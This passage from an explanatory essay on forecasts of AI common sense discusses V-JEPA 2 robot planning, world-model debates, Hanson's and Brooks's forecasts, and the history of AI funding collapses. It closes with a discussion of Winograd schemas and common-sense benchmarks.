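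The user sets a task by giving the system a photograph of the desired result. The system encodes the photograph and the current camera image, uses its predictor to estimate the outcomes of many possible movements, and measures how far each outcome is from the goal. Suppose the goal is encoded as (5, 2). If moving left would lead to (2, 2) and moving right to (4, 3), the distances are 3 and 2, so moving right is better. The real system samples 800 movements, draws new samples close to the best ones, and does this ten times. The robot then makes the best movement it found, takes another picture and plans again.

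Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan. Assran and colleagues also tried the procedure with Cosmos, a model that predicts by generating video. Planning then took four minutes per movement, or more than an hour to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, and Cosmos failed every attempt at that task. The comparison isn't quite even, because they adapted Cosmos to the robot themselves and could give it only a tenth as many samples. Still, a robot is at a disadvantage if it has to generate detailed video of each possible outcome before it moves.

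### What V-JEPA 2 and its successors can do

V-JEPA 2 learned from a million images and more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube. Assran and colleagues then tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate robot movements from more than a million recordings. Each success rate below is an average over the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

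| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty gripper to a target position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move to a target while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move to a target while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but the robot had considerable help. For the last two tasks, people had already broken the task into steps by giving the robot photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the final one. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Planning further ahead is difficult because errors accumulate from one prediction to the next and the number of possible sequences of movements grows exponentially.

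Assran and colleagues also tested whether V-JEPA 2 could predict what people will do, which is closer to predicting that an audience will raise its arms. They showed it videos of people cooking and had it name the next action one second before it began. Averaged over the different kinds of action, its top five guesses included the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead, and the researchers don't know how well it would do outside kitchens.

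*V-JEPA 2.1*, released in March 2026, fixed a weakness in V-JEPA 2's encodings. The earlier model had calculated its error only for hidden patches, so training did little to make the encoder preserve local detail in the visible ones. The encodings were good enough for recognising actions but poor for judging distances. Mur-Labadia and colleagues calculated the error for visible patches as well, used 142 million images instead of one million, and doubled the size of the largest encoder to two billion weights. In their tests with a cup, the success rate for grasping rose from 60% to 70%, and to 80% when the system planned eight steps ahead. The rate for picking up and placing the cup stayed at 80%. Each task was attempted only ten times, so the rise from 60% to 80% means two more successful grasps, which could be luck.

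The episode shows that an encoder that learns which details to ignore can discard ones a task needs. A cup's exact distance from the camera may matter little for recognising that someone is washing up, but a robot needs it to close its gripper in the right place. Common sense includes knowing which details matter for a task, but here the researchers had to notice the problem and change the loss themselves.

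The newest video encoder in this line is *LeVJEPA*, from August 2026. When Kuhn and colleagues trained it and V-JEPA 2 on the same videos, LeVJEPA reached similar or better accuracy with 5.6 to 20.8 times less compute. However, it learns by matching different views of the same moment rather than by predicting later moments from earlier ones, and they tested it only on recognising objects and actions. A system that uses it would still need another component to predict and plan.

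The amount of video used to train V-JEPA 2 is a problem for LeCun's argument about quantity. A four-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had about 17,500 waking hours to see the world. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 50 times as many hours of video, yet it can't do what a four-year-old does in a kitchen. Children also touch things, choose what to look at and hear people talk about what is happening. In the experiments Gunning summarises, infants who had seen very little already expected objects to hold together. Some of what the model lacks may therefore be interaction or built-in structure, which more passive video might not supply.

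### AMI Labs and LeCun's dates

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris. It announced its first big funding round, of $1.03 billion, on 9 March 2026. According to AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Yann LeCun AMI Labs*, the round valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money and was the largest seed round ever in Europe. AMI Labs wants to build systems that understand the real world, have lasting memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. It mentions uses in industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare.

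A billion dollars is a lot for a new company with no product, but Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together put that much into capital projects about every half day in 2026. If world models need as much compute as language models, AMI Labs will have to raise far more. The published JEPA models are much smaller than large language models, with at most two billion weights, so the company can at least test its ideas without the largest data centres.

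LeCun has given few dates. In October 2024 he said that getting all the parts of such a system to work would take years, if not a decade, which would mean about 2034 at the latest. In January 2025 he said that something better would replace the current language-model approach in three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030. According to *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, AMI Labs is not expected to have a saleable product for around five years, which would be about 2031. None of these dates is a forecast of common sense as such, and they don't show that LeCun has become more or less optimistic, because a working system, the end of an approach and a product for sale could easily arrive in different years.

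There is little outside evidence of how the work is going. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a September panel discussion where Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president of world models and a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, said the company was in a "research and building phase" but did not discuss its product plans.

### Fei-Fei Li's different use of "world model"

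LeCun uses the term for something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as he put it on a podcast that ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded the company World Labs, uses it more broadly. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), she divides world models by what they produce:

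- A renderer produces images for people to look at, and these only have to look right.
- A simulator produces the state of a scene, with shapes and physics accurate enough for an architect or a robot's training program to rely on.
- A planner produces actions.

V-JEPA 2-AC is a planner in these terms. Li thinks simulators matter most, because a system that represents a scene's geometry and physics can use them to derive both images and the effects of actions. *Atlas* (2026) describes a model from her company, World Labs, that generates images, video and 3D scenes from text or a few photographs. Given one photograph of a robot, for example, it generates a plausible view of the robot's back. JEPA produces no images, and an encoder that discards the details of a tree's leaves would be a poor starting point for a system that has to draw the tree.

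When a company reports progress on "world models", it may have improved the quality of its generated video without learning anything about how AI should act. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports her view that researchers don't yet know what a world model should include, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence they want.

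Li is cautious about planners. She says almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the past two years took place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few objects and short tasks. The V-JEPA 2 tests, with a cup, a box and a carefully placed camera, fit that description.

### Do language models already have world models?

The main objection to LeCun is that a network may have to learn about the world to predict text well. A network can better continue a story in which someone knocks a glass off a table if it has learned that a falling glass is likely to break. It might store thousands of phrases about broken glass, but a rough model of falling objects would cover far more stories with fewer weights. Hinton holds a similar view and thinks language models already understand. Many current models also train on images, so objections to learning from text alone apply less to them than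 to earlier models.

The best-known experiment in favour of this is from 2022, when Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves. They then trained a separate program that could tell from the model's internal activity which squares were empty and which player's discs were on the others. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position, which showed that it had built a representation of the board and was using it.

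A 2024 experiment suggests otherwise. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. As 蒋 describes it, the model could give a reasonable route but did badly when it had to make a detour. Someone with a mental map of the city can work out another way round a closed street. The model had learned a lot about which turns follow which, but it apparently hadn't learned a map good enough to plan with.

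The two results are compatible. Training a model to predict the next item can produce a usable model of the world, as it did for Othello, but it can also produce good predictions without one. The taxi experiment is more worrying for common sense, because the problem was hidden on normal routes and appeared only when conditions changed. But both experiments used small models trained on one narrow kind of data, so they don't settle what a much larger model has learned from most of the internet.

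Developers may be able to combine what models learn from language and from video. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's encodings to a robot model built on a language model, and the robot model's success rates on two sets of simulated tasks rose by 7.4% and 6.7%. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder, which had learned without any text, to a language model with about eight billion weights and got the best results for that size on several tests of answering questions about videos. Both results support LeCun's claim that video teaches something that language models lack. They also suggest that companies with the strongest language models could add it themselves, in which case LeCun could be wrong that language models are a dead end, even if he is right about what they lack.

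## The view that AI forecasts rise and fall with funding

Robin Hanson, who took the sceptical side of the bet on Hinton's forecast, prefers the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out rather than from the details of the present one. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether LeCun or the builders of language models are right. By his count, people have expected machines to transform the economy several times before. Each time they pointed to impressive new demonstrations, but then the excitement faded and investors withdrew much of their money. If so, a forecast made during a boom that AI will soon have human-like common sense is mainly evidence of high investment and excitement.

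Hanson was once caught up in an AI boom himself. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls reading "gushy" articles about AI as a graduate student in Chicago, believing them, and leaving for Silicon Valley in 1984 to join in. He worked on AI at Lockheed and then NASA until 1993, by which time the boom was over.

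### Hanson's case against the boom of the 2010s

Hanson's 2016 essay *This AI boom will also bust* argues by analogy with pipes and, despite its title, says almost nothing about earlier booms. An invention that helps only with the very largest pipes makes for spectacular demonstrations but adds much less value than one that makes every pipe cheaper, because most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. Hanson thought deep learning was like the invention for large pipes because it needed a lot of data and scarce experts. In his view, most firms that thought they wanted it would have done better to clean up their data and use linear regression, a simple statistical method more than a century old.

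Hanson was arguing against people who expected an economic upheaval. A well-known estimate from 2013 was that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson replied that even if driverless cars replaced most drivers within a few decades, automation would be no faster than in the past. For it to be faster, machines would have to take over ten more occupations of that size in the same period, and even that would be less than half of all jobs.

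This was a fair description of deep learning in 2016, when each use needed its own data and its own trained model. It fits language models less well. A small firm can now use a model someone else has trained, without collecting any data or hiring an expert, so the technology has reached many of the small uses.

Hanson compared the boom with earlier ones in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that people in the 1960s thought a machine able to play chess could do anything, because they didn't realize how many other kinds of problems there were. He granted that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was an unusually big step, but said that computing had occasionally produced steps of that size for seventy years and that most progress still came from many small improvements.

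From this he concluded that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive by surprise in the next five years. If it were equally likely to arrive in any of the next 200 years, the chance of it arriving in the next five would be 5/200, or 2.5%. But if progress consists of many small steps, and experienced researchers can tell that most of them are still to come, the chance is much lower.

The historical comparison is loose. On the podcast, Hanson said that booms come roughly every thirty years, listing the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s to 1990s and the 2010s. These gaps are uneven, and there were no electronic computers in the 1910s or 1930s, so those two booms must have been about automation in general. That leaves very few real precedents. Hanson also conceded that if people had made the same kind of forecast five times, the chance that it is right this time, though perhaps no more than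 one in five, could still be large enough to take seriously.

### The estimate of a century or more

Hanson's long estimate comes from a different exercise. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, the demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges had rated about 27% of its sentences as true. This made him wonder how far the field had come in twenty years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he puts it at 5–10% of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. The other veterans he asked at the conference roughly agreed.

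If the pace stays constant, the time needed for the whole distance is

total years = 20 ÷ fraction covered in 20 years

which gives 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years or 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years. Twenty of those years had already passed, so between 180 and 380 remained. Hanson put it more cautiously as at least a century, and possibly a great many centuries.

He went on asking experts he met, always about their subfield as people had defined it twenty years before, so that they couldn't choose an area just because it had done well. Some of the answers he had collected by 2017 were:

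| Subfield, expert and year | Progress in 20 years | Total years at that pace | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 400 | none |
| Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan, 2012) | 10% | 200 | none |
| Natural language processing (Claire Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 100 | not given |
| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar, 2014) | under 1% | over 2,000 | faster |
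| Constraint reasoning (Francesca Rossi, 2015) | 10% | 200 | slower |
| Language (Henry Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 200 | faster in the last five years |
| Explanations that people can understand (Thore Husfeldt, 2017) | under 0.5% | over 4,000 | not given |

Hanson told AI Impacts that when people give a date for AI in general, they think in the abstract and overlook the obstacles. But someone who has worked on one problem for twenty years knows what still doesn't work.

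However, the answers are only as good as the experts' judgment of how far their fields are from human level. Rossi said constraint reasoning had come 10% of the way. Boi Faltings and Kautz were asked about nearly the same field, solving constraint satisfaction problems, and said machines had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. The three must have measured progress against different goals.

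The calculation also depends heavily on assuming a constant pace. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in the past twenty years, and its pace now doubles every decade, so that it covers 5% in the next decade, then 10%, 20% and 40%. After forty years it has covered 80% of the distance, including the first 5%. At the following decade's pace of 80%, the remaining 20% takes two and a half years, for a total wait of about 43 years instead of 380. Of the last four experts on Hanson's list, who answered between July 2015 and September 2017, three had noticed faster progress in recent years.

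A larger 2016 survey with the same kind of question gave much earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that progress continues at the average rate researchers have seen, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. On these assumptions, the answers Hanson collected imply a wait of 372 years, and those from the 2016 survey imply 36. Among people who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield, the figure was 142 years. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests several reasons for the gap. Hanson's sample was small, and he asked people in conversation, where they may have been inclined to agree with him. People who are asked directly for a date may also be too optimistic, as they are about when they will finish their own projects.

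The 142-year estimate is the most useful of these figures because it comes from a proper survey of people with the experience Hanson wanted. But they answered in 2016, before the transformer existed, and the calculation assumes that progress continues at the pace they had seen up to then.

### Brooks's dated forecasts

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, also expects long delays, but he gives dates. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of forecasts about AI, robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to score it every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the developments on the list would happen "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

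Brooks's best result is his forecast that AI researchers would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he counts language models as that next big thing. They became famous in 2023, and the transformer paper dates from 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year. Language models are also a form of deep learning, so a strict judge might not count the forecast as correct.

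Brooks made mistakes in both directions. He expected no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032, but by the end of 2024 Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one. He doesn't accept this as a plain miss, because the cars can call on remote staff when they get stuck. He was too optimistic in expecting a conversational program that keeps track of long-term context to be in use by 2025.

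In July 2026 Brooks scored seven more forecasts early, as Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, explains. Two of them said that robots would not be helping old people in and out of bed, or carrying parcels from a van to inside the front door, before 2028. He saw no working demonstration of either and marked both as correct. Nineteen forecasts remain open, and none has a date before 2030. They include:

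- an affordable robot that can find its way around almost any American home: no earlier than 2035
- a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog: no earlier than 2048
- a robot that understands the existence of humans as a six-year-old does: not in his lifetime

The last of these comes close to common sense in the broad sense, and for Brooks it lies beyond 2050.

Brooks's record is good, but his method of scoring favours caution. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" counts as correct if the development arrives in 2028, any time later or never, so only an earlier arrival can refute it. Brooks says that reality has mostly been slower than he expected, which supports his view on robots. This is weaker evidence about work done entirely on a computer, because his list has few forecasts about it.

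### Three times the money left

The outside view depends on history, and the three best-known collapses differ in who made the promises and who withdrew the money.

The earliest example is machine translation. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM used a computer to translate about sixty Russian sentences into English, with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought machine translation in important fields might be achieved in three to five years. American military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so they paid for research at about a dozen institutions.

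By 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher, had explained why the promise would fail. He asked how a program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that "pen" must mean a playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that good translation requires common sense, an endless supply of such facts about the world, and thought it hopeless to give them all to a machine.

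In 1964 the sponsors set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). It reported in November 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of anything useful. According to the committee's figures, published by the National Academies, the government spent $19.8 million: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and that interest in the subject became "almost shameful". Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, puts the gap at about a decade. Some activity continued, and the US Air Force began using a new translation system, Systran, in 1970.

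The second collapse happened in Britain. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes the Science Research Council as the main funder of scientific research at British universities. The council was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and it asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill says his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

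Some of those researchers had made bold promises in their letters to him. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973) mentions forecasts of an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s, and of machines more intelligent than people by 2000. Lighthill compared these with the results of earlier forecasts and was not impressed. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, which made methods that worked on toy problems fail on real ones. If a program has ten options at every step, looking six steps ahead means checking a million sequences, and looking twelve steps ahead means checking a trillion.

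Lighthill divided the field into automation for industry, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that included general-purpose robots. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected researchers to abandon the bridge within 25 years, while the other two areas merged into engineering and brain science. McCarthy objected that this scheme left out AI as most of its researchers understood it, the study of problem-solving in its own right. The council sided with Lighthill, and British AI shrank to a few universities. Edinburgh, whose robot Freddy could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, struggled to get money for robotics until the early 1980s, when the government launched a large new computing programme.

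In the third collapse, much of the money came from customers. An expert system is a program that applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Brooks recalls in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that promoters said expert systems would capture everything experts knew and let companies lay off their workers. Some systems did save money, including XCON, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by the mid-1980s. Japan's government started a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers that could reason and converse, and DARPA responded with an American programme.

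Companies ran this software on special computers called Lisp machines, after the programming language they used. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations could by then run the same programs for less money. That year Jacob Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office and made deep cuts to AI funding, dismissing expert systems as clever programming. Many of the systems had also become hard to maintain, since each new rule could conflict with old ones. The makers of Lisp machines went out of business, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing a machine that could hold a conversation. The useful systems stayed in service, and the technique survived in ordinary business software.

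### Cyc and the attempt to write common sense down

Expert systems contained no knowledge outside their specialty. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to say that a program for diagnosing skin diseases would diagnose a rusty old Chevrolet with measles. He thought giving a machine the general knowledge people take for granted would fix this, and in 1984 he began Cyc, the largest attempt so far to write down common sense by hand.

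Lenat's staff entered facts, such as that people stop buying things after they die, in a formal language that a computer could reason with. Many such statements are true only in some contexts. For example, vampires don't exist, but in fiction Dracula is a vampire. The staff therefore stored knowledge in separate compartments, one for each set of assumptions.

This was difficult because each fact could interact with all the others. In one well-known case, the staff gave Cyc a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but no one had written a rule that holding a razor doesn't make it part of a person. The program treated "Fred while shaving" as including the razor, and asked whether Fred was still a person.

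Lenat estimated that the work would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, according to a 1986 Time-Life book. Other accounts of the project's origins mention 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. Lenat expected that after about ten years of this work, the program would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

The first money came from MCC, a Texas research consortium that American computer and electronics companies had founded in response to Japan's plans. In the mid-1990s Lenat moved the project to a new company, Cycorp, which was funded by contracts with businesses and with government agencies, many of them in defence and intelligence. The writer Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 history of Cyc, puts the total at about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc was used for tasks such as searching medical records, but it never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading,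 and by the time Lenat died in 2023 few people in AI still expected it to.

The number of rules came to 120 times the 1986 estimate. The effort was about six times the 1986 estimate, but within the range of the larger estimate. So Lenat may have had a fair idea of how much work his staff would do, but he was wrong about what it would achieve.

### Whether the cuts caused the stalls

Progress in AI does not simply follow funding. Cyc started just before the second AI winter, had paying sponsors throughout, and worked only on common sense for four decades, yet it did not do well. Its approach was the problem, and more money would have paid for more rules without fixing that.

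Machine translation had also stalled before it lost its funding. Bar-Hillel's objection came six years before the ALPAC report, and the sponsors set up the committee because they were already disappointed. The cuts may still have delayed a recovery. The field's next big advance came around 1990, when IBM researchers had a program learn from millions of sentences of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French. That required a large collection of digital text and enough computing power to process it, neither of which existed in 1966, so steady funding is unlikely to have brought this method forward by twenty years.

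The British cuts look more like a cause. Edinburgh's robot was making progress when Lighthill wrote, and he was an outsider to the field. But American laboratories kept much more of their funding during the 1970s and didn't build a general-purpose robot either. Britain lost researchers and a strong position in the field, but the cuts probably did less damage to the science as a whole.

Neural networks are the clearest case of progress without much money. Brooks counts about sixty years from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 to the systems of the 2010s and after, though 1943 to 2012 is nearly seventy, and says people declared the approach dead many times. Hinton started a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, the year Lighthill wrote his report. He later found little support for this work in Britain and moved to California, where he began the collaboration that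 led to the 1986 paper on backpropagation. In 2004, when most researchers in the field had lost interest, he used a modest Canadian grant to bring together a small group that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

None of these researchers needed a boom to develop their ideas, but they did need much faster hardware to show that the ideas worked, and other people paid for it. The present boom started in 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network that ran on two graphics cards. The cards were designed for video games, so gamers had in effect financed the chips.

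Funding therefore seems to matter less for finding ideas than for trying them at scale. A few stubborn people on small grants can keep an idea alive through an AI winter, but an idea that depends on large amounts of compute has to wait for someone to pay for it. Even the small grants have to continue for a long time, though. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes a contribution he made forty years ago to a method now central to drones and mobile robots. It took thirty years to become practical, longer than any boom has lasted.

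### How promises and funding drive each other

Forecasts and funding influence each other in a cycle. Researchers who want money for a hard problem have to promise results, preferably within the few years that a sponsor will wait. When a striking demonstration makes the promises believable, sponsors fund the work, and more people join the field and make promises too. After the deadline passes, a reviewer or new manager appointed by the sponsor compares the results with the promises, and the sponsor moves its money elsewhere. The researchers who remain make more careful forecasts until a new technique produces the next striking demonstration.

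A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of *This AI boom will also bust* describes how a single technique goes through this cycle. Somebody finds a trick that solves a problem no one could solve before, and enthusiasts promise that it will also solve problems that look similar. People are later disappointed by those promises, even though the trick still works.

Funding can favor overly optimistic forecasts even when nobody lies. Suppose a problem will take twenty years to solve, and five laboratories make honest estimates of 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32 years, which average exactly 20. A sponsor who wants results will fund the laboratory that estimates 8 years, and will be disappointed twelve years before the problem is solved. If more laboratories compete, the winning estimate is likely to be even more optimistic.

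Rivalry between countries strengthens the loop. Japan's promises for the Fifth Generation project helped persuade American companies to set up MCC and the American government to start its own programme, so the same forecast led to funding in both countries. When the promises failed, the disappointment spread across borders too, and affected people who had never made them. Hutchins observes that for years after the ALPAC report, the public and other scientists took it as settled that machine translation was hopeless.

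Recent forecasts don't follow funding this closely. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the expected dates for transformative AI became much earlier at the start of 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, they moved to later than they had been before those models. Spending on data centres kept rising throughout. Forecasters were responding to news about what the models could do, and funding affects those capabilities only after a delay.

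### The reply that this boom is different

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that the real question was whether any evidence showed that "now is different". On the podcast, recorded when GPT-3 was still the latest sensation, he described what would count as evidence. Investors would bid up the prices of computer and software companies more than they had in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Automation would spread through the job market in a new way. He had looked for such a change in data on about 900 kinds of job from 1999 to 2019 and had not found one. Above all, customers would pay for the new systems.

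He had already bet on that last point, telling his colleague Alex Tabarrok that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion. The Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) set the deadline at the start of 2025, and Hanson lost. By May 2025, expectations had risen so far that two people betting on whether AI would crash, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, treated OpenAI revenue of less than $1.6 billion for 2025 or 2026 as a sign of a crash. That threshold is well above the most Hanson had thought the models would earn.

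Revenue growth since then has also been unusual. Software companies normally slow down as they get bigger, but *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* estimates that OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%. Hanson has not been willing to count such trends, and according to *AI 45 to be determined*, a newsletter from January 2024, he wanted to add up only the value of AI assets that already existed. That protects forecasters from hype, but they will recognise a real transformation only after much of it has happened.

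The difference in compute is at least as important. American agencies spent about $200 million in today's money on machine translation before ALPAC, which would cover a day and a half of OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026. Extra compute also improves AI more than it used to. With the search methods Lighthill criticised, a program that has ten options at each step needs a thousand times as much computing power to look three steps further ahead. Neural networks, by contrast, have kept improving on a wide range of tasks as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. Money can therefore buy progress in a way it could not in 1973, although each improvement costs more than the last.

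Brooks was not persuaded when a reader suggested that technology now spreads faster than it used to. He answered that everyone in his earlier examples had also believed that this time was different. He is right about that, but most of them could not cite billions of dollars in revenue from customers. The makers of Lisp machines also had paying customers, though on a far smaller scale, and lost them once ordinary workstations could run the same expert systems for less.

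Revenue also weakens the loop without breaking it. A company that sells a useful product can survive a missed forecast, whereas a translation laboratory that depended on defence grants in 1966 could not. But some of the industry's money still depends on promises. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* points out that investors have valued AI companies on the prospect of a transformative technology, and cites an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that the industry's revenue in 2030 will fall $800 billion short of the $2 trillion it needs to pay for its computing.

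For common sense, the reply is a strong objection to Hanson's arithmetic but a weaker one to his caution. His estimate of 200 to 400 years assumed a constant pace of progress, and few people who have watched language software since 2012 would now say that its pace has been constant. But robotic grasping, which Dollar put at less than 1% of the way to human ability, has much further to go, and customers who pay for code and text are not funding the development of machines that can handle everyday tasks in a kitchen.

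## Whether current systems have common sense

Hinton thinks that language models already understand, while LeCun thinks they lack the knowledge of the physical world that common sense depends on. Part of this disagreement is about systems that exist today, so researchers can test it. The best models now answer most everyday questions correctly and can learn simple new games in fewer moves than people need. They are less reliable when the answer depends on the details of a picture, and far behind people at controlling a body.

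### Winograd schemas

For most of the 2010s, a well-known test of common sense in machines was to work out what a pronoun refers to. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 and named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar example. Levesque's first test sentence was "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" must mean the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" must mean the suitcase.

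The two versions have the same grammar. To choose the right noun, a reader has to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen depended on the same kind of fact.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* how the pairs guard against tricks. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun is right about one version and wrong about the other, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve by noticing which words often appear together. For example, he ruled out a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People get about 95% right,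 and it seemed that a program could come close only by knowing what people know.

In 2016, the year of the bet between Chace and Hanson, six programs entered the only contest ever held for the Winograd Schema Challenge. The best program got 58% on 60 pronoun problems taken from books and magazines. Within three years, programs had largely solved the challenge. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan's group reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, using a language model trained on a large amount of text and then on similar problems. By November another group had reached 90.1% on the same set.

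Kocijan later wrote a history of the challenge with four co-authors, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped create it. They concluded that solving the sentences did not prove common sense, partly because some could still be solved with shortcuts. In 37 of the 273, a word association gives the answer. For example, if a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees.

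These 37 easy sentences can't explain the result by themselves. A score of 90.1% means about 246 right answers, so even if the program got all 37 right, it still had to get 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. But Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments from 2021 in which scores fell significantly after the experimenters tightened the marking and corrected for giveaways in the sentences and for knowledge that had leaked in from the training data.

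Their more important reason is that the test rested on an assumption they now call a mistake. People use common sense to work out what "it" means, so the creators assumed that a machine would have to as well, but a machine may do the same task in a completely different way. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding.

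Researchers tried to save the Winograd schema test by building bigger collections of sentences. The best known, WinoGrande, had about 44,000, written by paid online workers, and used a filter to remove those with clues that gave away the answer. Many of the sentences still didn't meet Levesque's conditions, and language models soon scored close to humans.

The 2022 verdict was fair for the programs of 2019, which may have been able to use information about sizes only to choose between two nouns, but it is weaker for current models. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might be to read a long document and answer open questions about it, or to carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now routinely do both.

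### Humanity's First Exam

Current models still make mistakes that would surprise a child. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) set out to measure how often. They sorted failures that people had posted on social media into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects and working out where an arrow points. They then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure to answer it correctly had to seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

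For each of these questions, Kelly and colleagues wrote variants with the same logic but different details, and at least one model also had to answer each variant incorrectly. Four people then tried every original question using only pen and paper. Kelly and colleagues threw out a question and its variants if fewer than three of the four people got it right, or if a later check found it ambiguous. This left 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all, and 58% of them come with a picture. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

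They put every question to 18 models six times. The five best did as follows:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right every time across a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

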